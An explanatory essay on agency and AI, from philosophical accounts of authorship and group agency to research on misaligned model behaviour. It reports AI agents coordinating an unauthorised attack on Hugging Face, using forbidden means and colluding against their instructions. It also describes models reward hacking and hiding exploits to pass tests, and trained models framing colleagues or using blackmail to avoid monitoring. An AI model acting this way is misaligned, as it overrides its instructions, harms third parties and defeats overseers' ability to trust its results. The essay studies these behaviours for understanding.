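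Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo coined the word "midtension" for cases that lie between intending something and extending one's mind with a tool. Midtension takes place when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional production of something, while the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the product. They illustrate the idea with a speaker who starts to say that Deleuze's writing is "too..." and can't find the next word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and goes on. The opinion and the finished sentence are still the speaker's, even though the colleague supplied the word.

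Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use "depth" to describe how closely a person and a system interlock. At the shallow end, the two exchange finished works, or whole sentences and paragraphs. At deeper levels they exchange single words or notes, then letters and small movements. The deepest levels, which involve prostheses and brain implants, are not yet in ordinary use. A second dimension, "width", is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo reserve the term "midtension" for the middle depths. Typing a prompt into an image generator and waiting for a picture is too shallow to count, and they class it with conversation. An autocomplete that finishes a programmer's line as she types is a better candidate.

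The definition's weak point is its reliance on a sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust or laziness, or because they fear that their own work is worse. Suppose two writers accept the same paragraph from the same program after the same keystrokes, but one feels that the paragraph is hers and the other feels like a fraud. Under the definition, only the first case is midtension, although the program contributed equally to both. The definition therefore covers both how an action came about and how the person feels about it, and these can fail to match, as they do for the tennis player.

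### One picture and its forces

Arielli tries to describe all the contributions to an AI-generated work in the same terms by treating agency like a vector, which has a magnitude and a direction. Each contributor pushes the work in some direction with a certain strength, and the result is the sum of these pushes.

His example is the prompt "a garden with people walking, in the style of Impressionism". Because the generator was trained on many paintings by Monet, the word "Impressionism" pulls the picture strongly towards gardens, water lilies and soft light. Degas's paintings pull it less strongly towards figures in motion. The people who built the generator also shape the picture through its architecture and through their choice and labelling of the data. The interface affects what the user can do, since it may offer only a text box or may let her mark part of the picture and regenerate it.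 The picture also depends on the user's words and on random noise, which nobody chose.

Suppose each pull on the picture is a pair of numbers. The first measures how far it moves the picture from empty landscape towards figures, and the second how far it moves the picture from sharp outlines towards haze. If Monet's pull is (−3, 4), Degas's is (2, −1) and that of the user's phrase "people walking" is (4, 0), the total is (3, 3), a hazy garden with a fair number of people in it. If she instead writes "a crowd in sharp focus", with a pull of (6, −5), the total becomes (5, −2), a sharper garden with more people. Her more specific wording has overcome Monet's haze, as Arielli expects specific prompts to do.

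Arielli orders users by how much they intervene. The least active users enter a word or two and accept the result. More active users write a detailed prompt, and those above them generate many pictures and choose among them. Others go further and edit the result, for example by masking a distorted hand and having the generator fill the gap again. The most active change the generator itself, perhaps by training it further on their own paintings. The order is plausible but rough. It ranks selection above detailed prompting only as a type of activity, and Arielli gives no way of comparing two particular users. A user who picks one picture out of a thousand may control the outcome more than one who adds three adjectives to her prompt.

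The numbers in the calculation are invented, and Arielli gives no unit or procedure for measuring real ones. Measuring agency this way would require a common scale for a painter's life work and a company's choice of text box. It would also require that the contributions can be added together, and there is good reason to think they can't.

Suppose judges rate how Impressionist a picture looks from 0 to 10. Pictures from a generator trained without Impressionist paintings score 1, whether or not the prompt mentions Impressionism. Pictures from a generator trained on many Impressionist paintings score 2 when the prompt doesn't mention Impressionism and 9 when it does. The mention alone adds nothing and the paintings alone add one point, so adding their separate effects to the original score of 1 gives 2. The other seven points come from the combination, and any rule for dividing them between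 the user and the painters would be a convention.

Real vectors do exist inside a generator. At each step from noise to picture, a common technique called classifier-free guidance has the generator predict twice which noise to remove, once without the prompt (e₀) and once with it (e₁). The program then combines the predictions:

e = e₀ + w(e₁ − e₀)

The difference e₁ − e₀ is a vector, and w sets how far to move along it from e₀. For example, if two of the many components of e₀ are (0.2, 0.5) and the same components of e₁ are (0.6, 0.3), then w = 1 gives e₁, while w = 3 gives (1.4, −0.1), which exaggerates the effect of the prompt.

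This arrow does not belong to any one of Arielli's contributors. The user chose the words, training determined how they affect the prediction, and a company may have fixed w without telling the user that it exists. Vector agency is therefore a metaphor, even though the machinery it describes uses vectors. It is still useful for suggesting experiments. A researcher can keep the prompt and the noise the same, change the setting or the training pictures, and see how the garden changes. This measures the difference a component makes in that situation, which is agency only in the weakest, causal sense.

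### The objection that agency is everywhere

If anything that makes a difference counts as an actant, the list of actants for the garden picture has no natural end, and includes the power station that supplied the data centre and the chair the user sat on. Lindstrøm's complaint about stretching the word "agency" is therefore even more serious for Latour than for Gell, whose indexes had to point to someone's agency. Arielli sees this danger and reserves "agent" for things with some internal control over what they do. This excludes the chair, but it also excludes a finished painting by Monet, which has no such control, although it is among the things whose influence he set out to describe.

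A related objection is that describing painters, engineers, a company and a user as contributors to the garden picture makes them sound like partners and hides their unequal power. The company decided whose paintings to copy and who may use the generator, and it can withdraw the service at any time. A living painter whose work is in the data may never have heard of the company. Her work could strongly influence the picture even though she had no say in these decisions, and a vector that represents only the strength and direction of her influence leaves out that lack of control.

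Latour answered each complaint. He agreed that calling something an actant explains nothing, and said that the explanation has to come from tracing how one thing changes what another does. The word's only purpose is to keep researchers from deciding in advance that people alone act. He also denied treating people and things as equals, and said he wanted to avoid assuming a difference between them before looking. He thought sociologists too often cite power as a cause when they ought to explain it. People find it hard to stay in charge of others by force of personality alone, so they build their advantage into walls, contracts and machines, which last longer.

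The reply about power works quite well for image generators. A company can shape millions of pictures because it holds the trained weights, runs the computers and designs the only interface the public can use. Its power changes if any of these changes. Arielli points out that users of commercial generators can usually do little more than write prompts and choose among results, while those with an open model and enough skill can retrain it. Publishing the weights therefore reduces the company's power, an effect we would miss if we only called the company powerful.

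Actor-network theory depends on being able to trace the links between people, models and data. If a company keeps its training data secret, neither a painter nor a sociologist can find out whether the painter's work contributed anything. The description will be most detailed about those who keep good records and let researchers in. An actor-network theorist can treat the secrecy as another link and describe its effects, but this doesn't reveal what the company has hidden.

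Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people use machines, accepts that people and artefacts shape each other but denies that they do so in the same way. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), she calls for an account that recognises these mixtures of people and things while restoring the differences between them. Her early research, in which she filmed people struggling with a photocopier that gave step-by-step instructions, shows why. The users could see the machine and discuss what to do, but the machine detected only the few actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button or opening a lid. When a user misunderstood an instruction but happened to press an expected button, the machine went on to the next step without detecting the mistake.

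Suchman's reply is better because it doesn't depend on finding fewer actants. We can still list everything that made a difference to the garden picture, then ask whether each actant could have understood what was happening, refused to take part, or changed the terms. The user can do all three to some extent. The company can change the terms for everyone. The painter could have refused if anyone had asked her, and the noise could do none of these things. Their positions within the action are therefore unequal, regardless of how much each affected the picture.

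### When a collection is one agent

The contributors to the garden picture don't together form an agent. Monet, the company and the user never shared an aim, and no process combined their views. A cabinet or a company board is different. Ministers may say that the cabinet believes a tax is unfair and intends to abolish it, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that such statements can be literally true.

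*Group Agency* (2011) starts from a minimal account of agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both to change the world when the two don't match. The book's example is a small robot that scans a table for fallen cylinders and sets them upright. What the robot is made of doesn't affect whether it is an agent, so a group can also be an agent if its members' organisation gives it these states and this capacity.

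Usually a group comes to act as one because its members intend to act together. List and Pettit analyse such joint intention into four conditions:

- Shared goal: each member intends that they promote the goal together.
- Individual contribution: each intends to do their own part in a plan for reaching it.
- Interdependence: each has these intentions partly because they believe that the others have them.
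- Common awareness: each believes that all this is so, believes that the others believe it, and so on.

Four friends who push a stalled car satisfy these conditions, but they don't yet form a lasting group agent. A group that goes on acting over time needs judgements on many connected questions, and it has to keep them consistent. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a museum committee of three will buy a picture if, and only if, it is original and fits the collection. Ada, Ben and Cleo vote as follows:

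| Voter | Is it original? | Does it fit the collection? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority holds that the picture is original, that it fits, and that the museum should not buy it, which contradicts the rule that all three members accept. This kind of contradiction is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone.

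The committee cannot follow the majority on every question and remain consistent. It could vote only on whether the picture is original and whether it fits, and let the decision follow from those votes. It would then buy the picture, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the committee as an agent in its own right. Its judgements depend entirely on its members and how they organise themselves, but one can't find out its judgement on a question simply by polling them on it.

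This solution gives Ben a reason to lie. He doesn't want the picture, so he has an interest in voting that it is not original. Cleo already thinks it isn't, so if Ben lies, the committee will record that the picture is unoriginal although two of its members believe it is original. A group can therefore meet every formal requirement of consistency and still represent the world badly, because its members pursue their own aims.

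### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large number of AI systems looked much more like a group agent than the contributors to a picture do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of copies of its models at the same time to test how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. Engineers call such copies agents, a term that doesn't imply joint intention, and OpenAI meant each one to work on its own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent one another over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

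METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied some 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each model wrote as it worked. They inferred the agents' beliefs and motives mostly from this reasoning, which may leave out what drove a model's behaviour.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, because the test's designers had not realised that some of the weaknesses did not lead to a solution. These agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them. They expected it to check how they had found their answers, although OpenAI had apparently not implemented such a check. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this search, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

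METR had other AI agents label the motives in the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed. They labelled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 agents were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

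The agents organized their work. One became a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Agents also marked shared resources with an owner and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another from acting. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

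Some of these rules changed what agents did. One agent asked the board to approve or veto a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed it as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the plan. When a shared file disappeared after an agent had left it unattended, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put up a replacement. The file's owner later thanked the teammate. But the rules also failed, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto of a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

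The best evidence of a collective aim comes from agents that risked their own tasks. Several tried experiments that were likely to end their run so that others could learn from the result. Some did so under pressure from agents whose job was to find volunteers. One wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." The volunteers' behavior is hard to explain if each agent was only after its own score. Yet many of them had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they gave up less than it seems. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

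On List and Pettit's minimal account, the board had something like the states of an agent. The agents pooled more findings than any one of them had, and they corrected some of these findings. An early theory about why their working environments kept restarting lost support as other agents reported cases that didn't fit. The agents also redirected their efforts when something seemed more promising. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined it. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but this doesn't count against the board as an agent, since agents can have false beliefs.

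The four conditions for joint intention are harder to establish. The agents shared a goal, and many took on part of a plan. There is also some evidence of interdependence. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Common awareness was patchier, because agents arrived at different times and often knew little of what distant teams were doing.

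Similarity among the agents could also produce much of this behaviour without any joint intention. About 95 per cent of them were copies of one model, working on similar tasks. Copies that face the same obstacle may well find the same solution, just as pedestrians all put up umbrellas when it rains. METR describes two agents that independently invented a mailbox directory for receiving messages within about five hours of each other. Few of the 100 joiners were assigned, which also suggests that most saw an opportunity and took it without being recruited. But similarity alone does not explain why an agent would drop a plan because another had objected.

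Whether the agents could have had joint intentions depends on what intentions are. On List and Pettit's functional account, a system has intentions if its internal states play the right role in producing what it does. Someone who thinks that intentions require a living body or a grasp of meaning would say that the agents had none, and that the veto was only one program's output changing another's.

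The board also lacked a reliable way to combine many judgements into one. Under its veto rule, a proposal passed if nobody objected in time, so the outcome depended on which agents happened to be reading. The rule can stop a single action, but unlike the museum committee's procedure, it can't keep the answers to connected questions consistent. Smaller teams with an owner and a shared plan came closer to acting as one agent than the 700 did together.

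It is also unclear whether the collective could outlast its leading members. Early on, one agent handed its notes to a successor with the same task. But in the early hours of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. The attack had also produced little of use to the agents, so the drop doesn't show how much the others depended on their coordinators.

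The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how well coordinated the activity was, which also weakens its evidence for group agency. The exchanges it quotes are better evidence that assignments, vetoes and sacrifices occurred than of how much these coordinated the board as a whole.

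People also contributed to the collective, though none posted on the board. OpenAI's staff launched the agents in parallel and gave some enough time to run for days, and the test's designers included the impossible tasks. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments so readily, but METR did not investigate this. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. The people who set the test therefore gave the agents the aim of passing it, but their instructions do not explain why the agents were willing to use forbidden means.

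## How training produces aims that nobody specified

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to use methods that their instructions ruled out. Training can produce a tendency like this even if nobody involved wanted it. Developers can't put their purpose into a model directly. Instead, they write an objective and choose examples, and training settles on one way of behaving. The result can depart from their purpose at any of these steps.

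### From an intention to a policy

The developers of the talkative program wanted people to get help, but a computer can't easily calculate whether someone did, so they used users' ratings instead. Suppose that most of the users they trained it on were lonely people who rated longer conversations higher. Training would then have strengthened whatever the program did in the conversations that scored well. After its release, other kinds of people used the program, and its behavior with them depended on how what it had learned happened to carry over.

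Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning. They call the number to maximise the reward, and a rule for what to do in each situation a policy. If training covers N situations, x₁ to x_N, a policy π has the score

J(π) = (1/N) × [R(x₁, π(x₁)) + R(x₂, π(x₂)) + … + R(x_N, π(x_N))]

Here π(x₁) is what the policy does in situation x₁, and R is the reward for doing it there. If the model picks its outputs at random, we also have to average the reward over the possible outputs.

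This formula depends only on what a policy does in the N training situations. Two policies that behave identically in all of them get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose ten situations never come up in training, and a policy could respond to each in three ways. Then 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies behave identically in training and differently outside it, and all of them get the same score. Policies that behave differently in training can also get the same score if the difference doesn't affect the reward. For example, if the reward comes from tests, a program that solves a problem earns the same reward as one that merely passes the tests for it.

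Training still ends with one policy, and which one depends on inductive bias, meaning what the network's design and the training procedure make easy to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect trained systems to pick up proxies, which are goals that correlate with the intended one during training. A system may learn a proxy because the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or because the system achieves it more often and so has more chances to learn from it. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

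A trained system can fail its developers in several ways, and its score on the written objective helps to tell them apart. If the talkative program answers an unfamiliar dialect with gibberish, it has made an error that doesn't tend towards any outcome. If it earns top ratings by flattering people, it is pursuing the written objective, which its developers wrote badly. If it keeps prolonging conversations with a user who gives long ones low ratings, it scores badly even on the written objective, because it is competently and consistently pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

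### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues also provided what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of it. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else was worth nothing, so the written objective matched what the researchers wanted. A computer generated too many different levels for the agent to succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

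The trained agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then put it in new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

In training, "go to the coin" and "go right" both earned 10 points in every level, so the score did not favour the intended policy. The agent crossed unfamiliar levels competently and went right each time, so the failure was not a random error. Nor was the agent following a badly written objective, because the reward was for reaching the coin and the agent failed to earn it.

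Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in different proportions of the training levels. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher proportions reduced it further. So few levels might be enough because a policy of going right would average 9.8 points instead of 10 if it missed every randomly placed coin. It would then score slightly less than a policy of going for the coin, and training can act on that difference.

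Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end may have responded to them to some extent. The researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and their agent hit the coin more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, suggests, however, that an agent may collect a few extra coins simply because it is good at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

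The amount of variety an agent needs in training is hard to predict from one game to another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar in a maze where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. They let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

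The CoinRun agent's exact goal is also hard to say. Its actor chose the moves, and its critic guided the actor's training by estimating how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. To separate moving right from reaching the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so it would be too simple to say that the agent as a whole had swapped one goal for another.

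In another maze, the intended goal was unclear. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. They count this as goal misgeneralisation only if they assume the agent was meant to collect lines. A developer who wanted "the yellow line" and had never thought about gems or red lines might not know which of the two the agent should choose. The agent then settles a question its maker left open, and it seems wrong to say that it went against the maker's purpose.

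A clearer departure occurred in a game with keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Collecting keys began as what Popa would call a sub-goal, but the agent kept collecting them after this no longer served the designers' higher goal.

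### Cheating on the test

CoinRun's reward was correct, but developers who train language models often have to use less reliable rewards. For example, they may reward a model when its code passes automatic tests. The model can earn the reward by solving the problem, but it may also be able to earn it by writing the expected answers into the code or making the program stop before the tests run. Getting a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking.

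Reward hacking is hard to measure because someone has to check whether the model really did the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) makes this easier by using a mathematical task in which a model can either find the answer or tamper with the testing program. It records whether the mathematics is correct separately from the test result. Models began to cheat after imitating worked examples, as few as 1 per cent of which showed cheating, and the cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. The developers' examples can therefore introduce a behaviour that their objective then rewards.

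Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on coding tasks where it could cheat. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating or by treating the tests as special cases. On one set of these problems, its rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Some copies of the model had first been trained in a character with a rule against gaming evaluations, and they also learned to cheat.

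During training, reward hacking is faithful pursuit of a badly written objective, because the model does exactly what earns the reward. Whether this is still true after training is less clear, as an evaluation of a more capable model shows. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. Sol hid code in its trial submissions that would reveal a task's secret tests, for example, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The resulting estimate depends enormously on how one scores these attempts:

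| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

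The different rows describe the same behaviour. Sol is extremely capable if the purpose of a task is to get past the automatic scorer, but much less so if it is to solve the problem by permitted means. Random error doesn't explain the cheating, since hiding an exploit in a submission takes skill. But Sol wasn't quite faithfully pursuing an objective either, because a model's weights normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so a pass doesn't reinforce anything. Sol may have learned to pursue scores on training tasks with similar scorers and carried the habit over to tasks whose rules forbade it. METR did not trace the tendency's origin, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how much a model cheats.

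### Emergent misalignment

Sol's cheating at least resembled what a badly scored training task might reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported a change that spread well beyond the training task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further, on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in January 2026. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the size of the effect in that version at about 20 per cent in GPT-4o and about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1.

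Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and tested how general it was. They wrote sets of wrong and correct advice on subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on each set. They then asked each model 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on the correct advice showed no such change.

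The comparison with correct advice makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. Wang and colleagues also replaced incoherent answers with new ones, so gibberish does not explain the result. A model that wrote flawed code on the training examples was doing what it had been trained to do. Those examples neither required nor penalized recommending bank robbery. If every example is a request for code, a generally malicious model can score as well as one that writes bad code but is otherwise decent, just as going right scored as well as going to the coin.

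This doesn't explain why training so often produces the broader change. Wang and colleagues found a clue when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They rewarded it for wrong answers without showing it examples to imitate. A reward carries far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. They suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes later work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that models learn the broad solution because training reaches it more easily than the narrow one.

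Misalignment was also easy to reduce, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to bring the rate in a model trained on insecure code down to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though some of the bad behaviour stayed above its original level on a broader set of questions. *Knowingly Wrong* also reports that Dubiński and colleagues found harmless fine-tuning can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resemble the original bad data. A low score after such fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the behaviour is now confined to certain contexts.

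It is doubtful whether emergent misalignment, as these questions measure it, amounts to pursuing an aim. The CoinRun agent overcame a series of obstacles to reach one place, whereas a model that says what it would do as ruler of the world is giving an opinion, not working towards anything. Models trained on different kinds of bad data also went wrong in different ways. The code models more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while the advice models more often gave users harmful advice. This looks more like a change of character than the adoption of a single goal.

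### When cheating spreads

Other experiments gave models something to work towards. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced a similar spread from cheating to other harmful behaviour in an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and put hints about how to cheat in its instructions. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

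The researchers then tested the models for other kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, the model was a trading assistant at a firm whose board would expand the AI trading program if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate a violation. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. An automated auditor also tested each model in a wide range of other situations.

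Misconduct in these tests increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to. The five runs that learned to cheat ended with average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny then repeated the training with an added instruction: "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." These models also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to. The reward and the loopholes were the same in both cases, so the reward alone cannot explain how far the misconduct spread.

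The researchers also tried to teach the model this attitude before it learned to cheat, hoping to reduce its later misconduct. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than any of the models that had not seen the documents.

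These results do not hold for every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic experiment on four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They compared these with models that had the same training but no chance to cheat. When the instructions described how to cheat, all four learned to do it under most settings. Cheating led to other misconduct much less consistently. After one version of the training, the small model Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another that differed only in its random starting point. In the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misconduct barely increased in one set-up and decreased in another. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers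 to their main questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Learning to cheat can therefore lead to other misconduct, but it doesn't have to. When it does, a badly written objective explains the cheating but not the other misconduct, since nobody rewarded a model for framing a colleague. Framing a colleague is also closer to pursuing an aim than expressing a malicious opinion is, because the model has to invent evidence that would help bring about a particular result.

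### Whether the model is playing a part

A more modest explanation is that the model has no aims and is only continuing a pattern. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, much of it fiction, and when a story describes a trading program that could get ahead by framing a colleague, the obvious continuation is for the program to do so.

This correctly describes how the model produces its output, but it is equally true of helpful answers, so it doesn't explain why the models that learned to cheat continued the story differently from those that had no loopholes to exploit. Stories also can't explain the behavior of the game-playing agents, which had never read any. The CoinRun agent may have had only a habit of moving right, but the mouse in the maze is harder to explain that way, since the route to the top right corner often leads away from it for a while.

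A better version of the explanation is that the model plays a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) traces this idea to Shanahan and colleagues' 2023 proposal to understand chatbots through role-play, and to the "persona selection model" of Marks and colleagues (2026). *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses the idea to explain Betley's result. An assistant that puts security flaws into people's code is probably malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code strengthens those traits in the character, which then shows them on every other subject. The theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the model does.

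There is quite good evidence for something like this. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. One of the most important was most active in passages where morally questionable characters were speaking, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. Some of the misaligned o3-mini models referred to having a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. The effect of Jose and Stastny's added instruction is also consistent with this, because cheating with permission is weak evidence of a dishonest character.

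Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models, and strengthening them induced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on relevant documents written by people did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Training on text about bad characters is evidently not enough. The model may have to produce the bad answers as the assistant, which the role-play theory could explain, but Vetter and colleagues think the typical wording of model-written text may also matter.

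Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a misaligned model is playing a role in the same way as a model that impersonates a historical figure. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as people such as Darwin, who would have accepted that a substance called the aether carries light waves. They measured how the model represented such claims internally with a probe, a simple statistical test trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. On their scale, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1.

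Training a model to play a historical figure raised its scores for the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model stood by those beliefs 14 per cent of the time when challenged. In a copy that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice, scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model stood by 56 per cent of the false claims tested. The gap remained when the role-playing models received the same amount of training. This counts against the idea that emergent misalignment is only role-play. But a more thorough method of training a character produced a model that defended its false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, with a smaller internal shift, so the line between playing a character and becoming one may not be sharp.

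Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring how plausible or coherent a statement seems to the model. The misaligned copy also gave misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of ordinary questions. Even if the probe does measure something like belief, a model's beliefs about history could change without the model acquiring an aim.

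## How to test whether a system pursues a goal

To find out whether training has given a model a goal, researchers need to distinguish goals from habits, accidents and changes of character. They usually start from Daniel Dennett's view that a system has goals if assuming it does helps predict what it will do.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with a chess player trying to predict a computer's next move. She could take the physical stance and work out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, but this would take an absurd amount of work. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing has broken, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the computer has information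 about the position and wants to checkmate her, then works out the most rational move.

Dennett thought it was a mistake to keep asking whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since its opponent will make the same predictions whether she talks about its beliefs or its stored information. He also held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour, so someone repairing the computer can take the physical stance without contradicting the opponent.

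To use the intentional stance, an observer has to start by assuming what a system's goals are. In chess, the goals come from the rules. In animals, they come from natural selection, so anyone can predict which way a mouse will go if it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Dennett thought this would work even on a distant planet, because an observer could work out what the creatures there needed to survive and reproduce. Training is also a kind of selection, but predicting a model's behavior from what its developers rewarded can fail. The CoinRun agent had been rewarded for reaching coins, but it later ran past them. An observer who started with the wrong goal would need a way to score it against others.

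The stance can also succeed too easily. Someone can predict that a rock will roll down a slope by assuming that it wants to reach the bottom, but gravity already predicts this without the assumption. A useful test has to measure how much assuming a goal improves the predictions.

### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, did without beliefs and desires and proposed three criteria for an agent:

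- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

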